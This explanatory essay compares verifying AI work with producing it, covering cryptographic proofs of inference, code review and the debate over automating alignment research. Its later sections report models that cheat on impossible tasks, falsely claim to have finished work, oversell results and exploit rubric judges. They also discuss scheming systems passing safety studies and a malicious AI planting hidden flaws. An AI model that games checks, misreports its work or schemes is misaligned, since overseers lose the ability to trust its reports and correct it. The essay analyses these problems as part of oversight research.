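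Proofs take a lot of resources partly because they must account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. This fits on one GPU only because the system handles one layer at a time.

In the fine-tuning rows, even verification takes longer than the work. A slowdown of 11,100 implies that the step took well under a second, while verifying its proof took about 40 seconds. A customer with the model, the data and a similar GPU would do better to repeat the step. The proof is useful to customers who can't do this, for example because the company keeps its model secret.

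Other systems have faster reported speeds. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, proved 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a small Gemma 3 model, with verification taking 1 to 3.7 seconds. Several of them work for Lagrange Labs, which developed the system, but Xia and colleagues came close to another of its published rates in their own test, measuring 57 tokens a minute against the published 64. Xia and colleagues also list a rate of 53 tokens a second, from a company's blog post, for a 31-billion-parameter model. That is far higher than the rate for any other system in their review.

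A customer can save money by asking for proofs of only some answers. If a proof costs 1,000 times as much as the computation, proving one answer in 1,000 roughly doubles the total cost. The company must commit to each computation before it learns which ones the customer will pick. If it cheats on 5% of requests, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one answer it can't prove.

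*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) applies a similar idea within a single answer. The company commits to all the intermediate values, then reveals only those along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and verifying takes about 12. By comparison, an earlier system took 388 seconds to prove a 7-billion-parameter model's whole computation and 2.4 seconds to verify it. But the proof grows from 183 kilobytes to about 3.4 megabytes, and checking one path can miss a change elsewhere in the network.

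Even a full proof shows only that the committed model produced the answer, so a wrong answer from that model passes. Xia and colleagues also point out that a company could choose weights for a large model that make it compute the same thing as a much smaller one. The proof would still be valid, but the customer would not get the large model they paid for.

### Checking answers or generating more

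A language model can need more computation to judge a written solution than to generate one. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) asked whether users with a fixed amount of computation should use it to check answers or to generate more of them.

Users who don't check can take a *majority vote*, in which the model solves the problem many times and the most common final answer wins. In the method with checking, the model generates S solutions and writes V separate assessments of each, and the user picks the solution with the highest average score. If an assessment is λ times as long as a solution, the total cost, measured in solutions, is

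S(1 + λV).

In the main experiment, λ was 2 and V went up to 32. Eight solutions with 32 assessments each therefore used as much compute as 520 solutions without any.

Earlier studies compared checking and voting using the same number of solutions, which made checking look efficient because it matched voting with a quarter as many. Singhi and colleagues included the computation used for checking and found it less efficient than voting. With Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics, checking needed 8 times as much computation to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. The test had only 128 problems, so that gain is five problems at most. With QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, checking needed 4 times as much computation to match voting and 16 times as much for a gain of 2.5%.

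Checking did better on hard problems, where the right answer may be too rare to win a vote. On the harder AIME 2024 competition problems, it nearly doubled voting's best result, though it needed 256 times as much computation. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions on the easier problems, so a user with a large compute budget has good reason to use some of it for checking. Even then, Singhi and colleagues recommend increasing the number of solutions faster than the number of assessments. Their fitted curves imply that a user with 100 times as much computation should generate about 14 times as many solutions, with 6 times as many assessments of each.

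Lu and colleagues later found only small gains from self-checking in strong models, as did Iyengar from extra judge calls on mathematics problems. These results also suggest that such calls are often a poor use of computation. But voting works only when answers can match exactly, as numbers do. Two correct programs or proofs rarely match, so their users need some kind of check. Running a test suite usually takes much less computation than having a language model write another program.

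### The Riemann hypothesis up to 100 million

A formal proof can take far more computing time to check than the calculation it replaces. In November 2026, a week before Alpöge released his full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another project announced a Lean proof that the hypothesis holds for zeros with imaginary parts between 0 and 100 million. According to the announcement, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mathstodon, the proof's library has over 6 million modules and 240 million lines, or 66 million without documentation and blank lines, and building it took more than 240,000 CPU hours on a supercomputer.

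Mathematicians have long checked the hypothesis numerically over limited ranges. They compute a real-valued version of the zeta function along the line where the real part is ½ and count how often its sign changes. Each change marks a zero on the line. They then use a method due to Alan Turing to confirm the total number of zeros in the range, on or off the line. Up to height 30, for example, there are three zeros, near 14.1, 21.0 and 25.0, so finding three sign changes shows that all of them are on the line.

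Platt and Trudgian (2020) used a fast version of this method, with rigorous bounds on rounding errors, to check about 12 trillion zeros in 7.5 million core-hours in *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to $3 \cdot 10^{12}$*. At the same rate, reaching 10⁸ would take about 250 core-hours, roughly a thousandth of the time for the Lean build. But the ratio depends heavily on the numerical method. *A systems theoretic look at the Riemann zeta function* (2026) describes a different method that took about 200,000 core-hours to cover the same range and also produces certificates that a separate program can check.

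That range contains 248 million zeros, so the Lean library has about one line per zero, which suggests that the proof is largely recorded computation. At that rate, a proof covering Platt and Trudgian's range would need about 12 trillion lines. Alpöge's proof covers every zero in 17 million lines because it uses a general argument.

Checking an export of the finished proof might take less time than the build, but the checker would still have to go through an enormous record of the computation.

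Lean's kernel checks every step, so the numerical software does not have to be trusted. This is a small benefit for a result that nobody doubted, and theHigherGeometer admired the project mainly as a feat of engineering.

### Reviewing AI-written code

For ordinary software, the part of checking that takes the most effort is usually a person reading the code. As a rough measure of that effort, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites an earlier study in which developers at Google spent an average of about 60 minutes actively working to get a change through review.

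If each review takes an hour and half of an AI agent's changes are acceptable, each accepted change takes two hours of review on average. Using the agent then saves time on a change that would take a developer a day, but not on one that would take 90 minutes. The share of acceptable changes may be lower than half. *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code* (Lines) reports that teams merge AI-assisted pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) at less than half the rate of human-written ones. Merge rates are only a rough guide, since a reviewer may reject a bad change within minutes or approve one with a hidden bug.

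Most recent figures measure how long a pull request stays open, including time when nobody is looking at it. Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* reports that median time in review was 441.5% higher with high AI adoption than with low adoption, and the median wait for a first review was 156.6% higher. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) draws on 22,000 developers and 4,000 teams that use the company's software. The longer times could mean that each review takes more work, or more changes are waiting for the same reviewers.

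Studies of public pull requests found the opposite pattern. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' changes had a lower median time to merge than people's in every month studied. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' changes merged faster, and that they received more comments, but the overall differences were negligible.

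Faster merging doesn't necessarily mean the code was easier to check, because many of these changes had no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular repositories. About 61% had no recorded review of any kind, and people took part in reviewing only 16%. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

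When people review AI-written code, they seem to discuss it slightly more. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found 11.8% more rounds of discussion than for human-written code. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers AI-related repositories from 224 organisations, found that human reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines over time, on both AI-written and other code. They may be paying less attention.

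AI can also make reviewing faster. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites a controlled experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI review assistant cut average review time by 23%. The software researcher Monperrus would take people out of checking altogether, because a model can write in seconds what a careful developer writes in a day. That would remove the delay of human review, but a model that reviews code makes mistakes too, and they may overlap with those of the model that wrote the code.

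Many projects seem to have compromised by having people review only some of the agents' changes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that, among projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went in unreviewed, compared with 41% of their refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes.

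## Judging open-ended work

People who review AI-written code can run it and see whether it passes its tests, but research plans, essays and policies have no such tests. Someone who reads two plans for reducing road deaths may feel sure that one is better, yet be unable to write a program that picks it.

The theory of NP assumes that such a program exists, in the form of a verifier V(x, w) that gives everyone the same verdict, and studies how hard it is to find a w that V accepts. There is no agreed V for a research plan. One comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* gives the example of finding the fridge that best fits a buyer's long-term values. The commenter doesn't know how to write a formula that is true of only that fridge. A formal proof that the fridge is best wouldn't help either, because the commenter couldn't tell whether it made the right assumptions about those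 values.

Another commenter objected to calling the fridge problem "outside NP". Theorists use that term for problems with an exact definition, such as counting the ways to make a logical formula true. The right count is well defined, but theorists generally believe it is hard to verify. The fridge problem has no exact definition, so it doesn't belong to any complexity class. This objection seems right, and it means that even a proof of P ≠ NP would give no reason to think that judging an essay is easier than writing one.

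### How judges go wrong

Work can be easy to judge even without a formal standard. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks *crisp* if they have clear criteria for success and *fuzzy* if they don't. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy, because nobody can say exactly what counts as a bus, but people do it easily.

Judging is harder when people don't know what standard they want to apply. A city council may want a fair housing policy without having decided whether fairness means equal rents, equal waiting times or priority for the poorest. More evidence about a policy's effects won't settle which meaning to use. A checklist would make the scoring consistent, but whoever wrote it would be deciding what fairness means on the council's behalf.

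In other cases people know the standard but can't apply it soon enough. It takes 15 years to find out whether a fridge lasts 15 years. A comment on Wentworth's post lists inventions whose problems became clear only after people had built and sold them, including zeppelins, supersonic aircraft and hydrogenated vegetable oil. A judge can try to predict the outcome, and we can measure the judge's accuracy on old cases whose outcomes the judge doesn't know.

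Judges can also err in a consistent direction. If each of 101 readers independently has a 60% chance of picking the better of two essays, the majority picks it about 98% of the time. But if the worse essay is more fluent, and each reader therefore has a 60% chance of picking that one, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and adding readers makes this mistake more likely. To detect such a bias, someone must know from another source which essay is better in at least a few cases.

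### Leike's argument that evaluation is easier

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed building AI systems that do this research while people focus on evaluating the results. His plan depends on work being easier to evaluate than to produce, which he argued is true in many domains.

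Spectators can tell who is winning a football match, though few of them could play in it. Shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Companies spend far less time assessing their employees than the employees spend working.

The examples vary in strength. Football has a scoreboard, which is an agreed way to check who won, and phone shoppers can read reviews by people who have used the phone for months. Leike contrasts phones with nutritional supplements, which buyers can't test without a laboratory. Sellers often sell supplements that don't contain what the label claims.

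His most relevant example is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, which he considers incredibly high given how little time they spent.

Much of that agreement could arise by chance. If two committees each accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would agree 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of the time. The actual committees achieved a little under 40% of the possible improvement over that rate. Shared biases may also have raised their agreement. Leike claims only that the example shows evaluation is easier than generation for the task of getting a paper into NeurIPS.

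He also gives exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. A malicious AI system could plant a flaw in a model by controlling the randomness in its training, and a reviewer who didn't know about this trick would miss it. If reviewers can't safely run a program, rewriting it may be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

Leike also argues that if evaluating alignment research were no easier than doing it, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to find a solution independently. This would be true even if people did all the research themselves, so anyone who doubts that people can evaluate AI-written alignment research should be pessimistic about human research too.

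Leike's plan doesn't require people to recognise every good result. If an AI system writes a program that relies on its hunch that some number is prime, but can't give any evidence for the hunch, reviewers should reject the program even if the hunch is right. They may then have to use a slower program, which Leike counts as one of the drawbacks of not being able to trust the system.

### His update in January 2026

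By January 2026 Leike was at Anthropic, where his team had focused for much of 2025 on helping people supervise AI systems on hard fuzzy tasks. In *Alignment is not solved*, he reported little progress on these tasks. The team's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks it had labels for didn't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had little to improve.

He still thinks AI systems can do much of alignment research, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in many parts of it. One measure is *performance gap recovered*, used when a weak model supervises a strong one. Suppose the weak model scores 60% on a task, and the strong model scores 80% after training on correct answers. If the strong model scores 75% after training on the weak model's answers, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the gap. To test how finished models behave, Anthropic uses an AI agent that tries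 to provoke a model into misbehaving, and another model that judges the result.

Where no measure exists, Leike suggests writing a list of criteria (a *rubric*), training models against it, and revising it until it is hard to exploit. Developers could also train models on examples of good research taste, or have them try many ideas and repeat the most interesting findings. He adds that decisions about taste take a small fraction of his team's research time.

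The time such decisions take is a poor guide to their importance, because choosing the wrong question can waste all the engineering that follows. Performance gap recovered is also limited as a measure, because calculating it requires correct answers. Researchers can therefore use it only on tasks that somebody can already check, and must hope that the methods they test also work on tasks that nobody can check.

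### The properties that people don't check

Wentworth's main objection is that the properties people can easily check usually don't include all the ones that matter. He has often sat at a desk with the screen in the wrong place and adjusted his neck without noticing. The pain came much later, and it took some effort to find the cause. Anyone buying a desk can check its height and whether it wobbles, but may not know to check where the screen will sit.

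He expects the same with AI-written alignment research. It will have the properties people know to look for and be bad in ways they don't notice. A single property that people can't verify is enough to make delegation fail if their survival depends on the system having it. He doesn't claim that most important properties are hard to verify.

Some of his critics point out that checking a product can be hard and still be easier than making a better one. This is a good reply for deciding who should do the work. It is weaker when a developer is deciding whether to release a powerful AI system, because the developer can also hold it back. A hidden flaw is a reason to wait, even if the developer could not have built a safer system.

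### Being convinced too easily

Another critic accepted part of Leike's argument about persuading others but thought people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, so bad alignment proposals may win support as readily as good ones. The critic pointed to the history of philosophy and cryptography, and added that formalising an argument doesn't help much, because people still need an informal argument that the formal concepts match the ones they care about.

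Christiano answered that recognising a good encryption scheme is clearly easier than designing one. The same is true of recognising an attack, or a good argument that a formal definition leaves something out. People make mistakes in all these tasks, but that doesn't make judging as hard as inventing. The critic replied that cryptographers first had to learn what makes a scheme good, and that acquiring this knowledge may have taken ten times as much effort as using it to design AES. The attack on HAWK showed that even this knowledge is incomplete.

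Other critics made the point with a counting argument. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals look promising to a reviewer, but only 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work. A system that picks a promising proposal at random has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of picking one that works, and the reviewer's approval can't improve these odds.

Christiano objected that the same calculation applies to proposals by people, and that it leaves out how good the reviewer is. He thought it more useful to imagine delegating the work to dishonest people. If the evaluation is short, they will find it easier to fool the reviewer than to do good work. But he expects good work to become the easier option fairly quickly when the evaluation is long and well-informed critics point out the flaws in each proposal.

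Wentworth replied that people who write a proposal can observe how they arrived at it, so they have evidence besides the finished text. This seems correct. The counting argument leaves out that nobody picks proposals at random, so their quality depends on how authors choose them. It is still unclear how much people can learn about the way an AI system chooses. Leike thought it unlikely that unaided people could reject every bad proposal. He hoped that AI assistants would help, and noted that rejecting a good proposal is less serious than accepting a bad one, because the system can produce more.

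### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that the answer depends on the type of research. He divides research by how people evaluate it:

- In "number go up" research, people check whether a score improved, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks.
- In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound, whether a hypothesis fits the data and whether the mathematics is right.
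- In *conceptual research*, they can only think and argue about it. His examples include philosophy, predictions about the distant future, and some political debates.

The division depends on how work can be checked, not on how much insight it requires. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research.

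He thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science and a weak one with conceptual research, where disagreements persist. Much alignment research is experimental, and researchers can run experiments on AI models faster than biologists can run theirs. But some of it is conceptual, including overall strategies and parts of the argument that a particular system is safe.

He plans to automate the experimental work first, then use it to improve how people evaluate conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who can't spot them, and test whether AI assistance helps. They could ask physicists outside string theory to reproduce recent string theory results with a model that never saw those results in training. They could also train models to forecast events that happened after the training data ends.

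These experiments would test methods such as debate between AI systems. Other experiments would study the systems themselves. If people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2. Success would be some evidence that the model can also do level 3, unless it deliberately behaves differently when people can't check its work.

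Carlsmith also recommends using evidence about how an AI system produced its work. He compares this to a detective judging an alibi. A detailed and consistent story is good evidence if the suspect couldn't have invented it, but the same story from a superintelligence would be weak evidence.

The plan is sensible, but researchers can plant only mistakes they can think of. A method that helps people find these might not help them find mistakes that no researcher has imagined, the kind that worries Wentworth most.

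Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a good automated alignment researcher without major conceptual advances. But he accepts that showing that it is safe is partly conceptual work, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

### Misleading safety assessments without scheming

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, think this final step could go badly wrong. They consider a plan in which AI systems help estimate the probability that the next system is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that this *overall safety assessment* could be disastrously overconfident even if the systems doing the research are not scheming.

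Part of the problem lies in individual results. Researchers can't safely test a possibly dangerous system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and someone has to judge what the results mean for the real system. Bowkis and colleagues think that human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed, and that models trained on it will learn to make the mistakes reviewers don't catch. AI systems may also make mistakes that people rarely make. One of their examples is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the researchers are looking for.

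An assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is right. Suppose a scheming system has a 50% chance of passing each of ten studies, while a safe one would always pass. If the studies are independent and researchers start from even odds, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%.

Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming system would pass every study. After ten passes, the probability of scheming is about 9%, more than 90 times as high as before. Although every result was reported accurately, it is an error to treat the ten studies as independent evidence. Research done by AI could make this error more common, because copies of one model share their training and assumptions and can produce far more papers than anyone can compare.

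Other sciences have made serious mistakes and corrected them. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on correcting mistakes later, because an overconfident assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

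When a reader raised a similar worry about shared errors under *Alignment is not solved*, Leike agreed it was a concern. He expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they could notice shared errors and adjust their instructions to the models. He also thought that most of the fuzzy decisions in a research project don't matter much. This is a reasonable answer while people can follow the work, but it doesn't help with mistakes that the reviewers and the models both make.

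In practice, Bowkis and colleagues disagree with Carlsmith less than it first appears. They also propose experiments on completed research that a model hasn't seen, and on tasks that experts can judge but other people can't. They are more doubtful that success in these experiments will carry over. They also point out that debate and similar methods break a question into parts without offering a good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on each other.

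### What AI researchers have managed so far

The evidence so far broadly fits Carlsmith's division. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that by January 2026 Claude was writing almost all research code, running standard tests of models mostly by itself, and doing most of the transcript reading. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents already work to improve scores on alignment measures that people have chosen, such as performance gap recovered. This work is useful and people can check much of it, but it gives little evidence of whether agents could identify an important failure that nobody has yet learned to measure.

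Since Sonnet 3.7, Claude models have also passed the research brainstorming interview that Anthropic's alignment team uses. This is some evidence of research judgement, but interviewers can like ideas that wouldn't work in practice.

A more direct test would be to give a model many pairs of research proposals, have it choose the better one in each, and compare its choices with those of experts. With 100 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so a model would have to score above 60% to show any judgement. But if the experts shared a bias, a model with better judgement than theirs could score lower than one that had the same bias.

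Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the meeting notes, documents and code from a finished project, then comparing how well agents and people continue it. This test is closer to real research, and the original researchers would be unusually well prepared to judge the results because they have already worked on the same question.

Models also tend to present weak work as finished. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes systems that oversell their results, leave out problems and claim to have completed work they haven't, mostly on harder tasks and ones that a program can't easily check. Bowkis and colleagues cite measurements on programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Programmers can catch much of this by running the code, but readers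 of a strategy paper have no equivalent test.

*Benchmarking real work* argues that tasks that are easy to score are also good for training, so benchmarks made from them tend to overestimate what models can do on other tasks. It suggests asking the maintainers of software projects whether they would accept an AI-written change. This is closer to the real standard but takes experts' time.

### Training with a rubric

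Rubrics can be used to train models on work that has no right answer. A model writes several responses, a judge scores them against the rubric's criteria, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more common. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that this soon stops working if the rubric stays the same. When they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write fiction, it learned to exploit the judge. Its scores rose almost to the maximum, but its stories did not consistently improve when compared with the original model's.

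They had a frozen copy of the original model compare stories in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. A story that beats five of the seven others on a criterion gets a reward of 5/7 for that criterion. They also added a new criterion to the rubric every 100 training steps, giving it half the total weight and dividing the other half equally among the earlier ones. By the time the model starts to exploit one criterion, another has become more important.

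The method relies on the model being a better judge than writer. Motwani and colleagues tested this by having models write several stories and pick the best through pairwise comparisons. GPT-5.2, as an outside judge, preferred the chosen stories to single attempts, and the advantage was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

Training with the growing rubric kept improving the stories after 1,000 steps, while methods with a fixed rubric levelled off within a few hundred. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On one fiction benchmark, with GPT-5.2 as judge, the trained model won 73.9% of comparisons with the original, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on a fixed rubric. On another, the difference was small (80.9 against 80.3). The method also raised scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations,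 by 14.6% overall and by 25.4% on its "consensus" subset.

The human comparison is good evidence for fiction, because pleasing readers is much of what a story is for. Higher HealthBench scores show that the answers meet more of the benchmark's criteria, but not that patients would be better off. The gap between meeting the criteria and being good would be larger for alignment research. A rubric might require researchers to state their assumptions, compare their proposal with earlier methods and report failed experiments. The proposal could meet all these requirements and still rest on a false assumption about how a more capable system will behave. Changing the weights makes the listed criteria harder to exploit, but it doesn't add any that the rubric's writers didn't think of.
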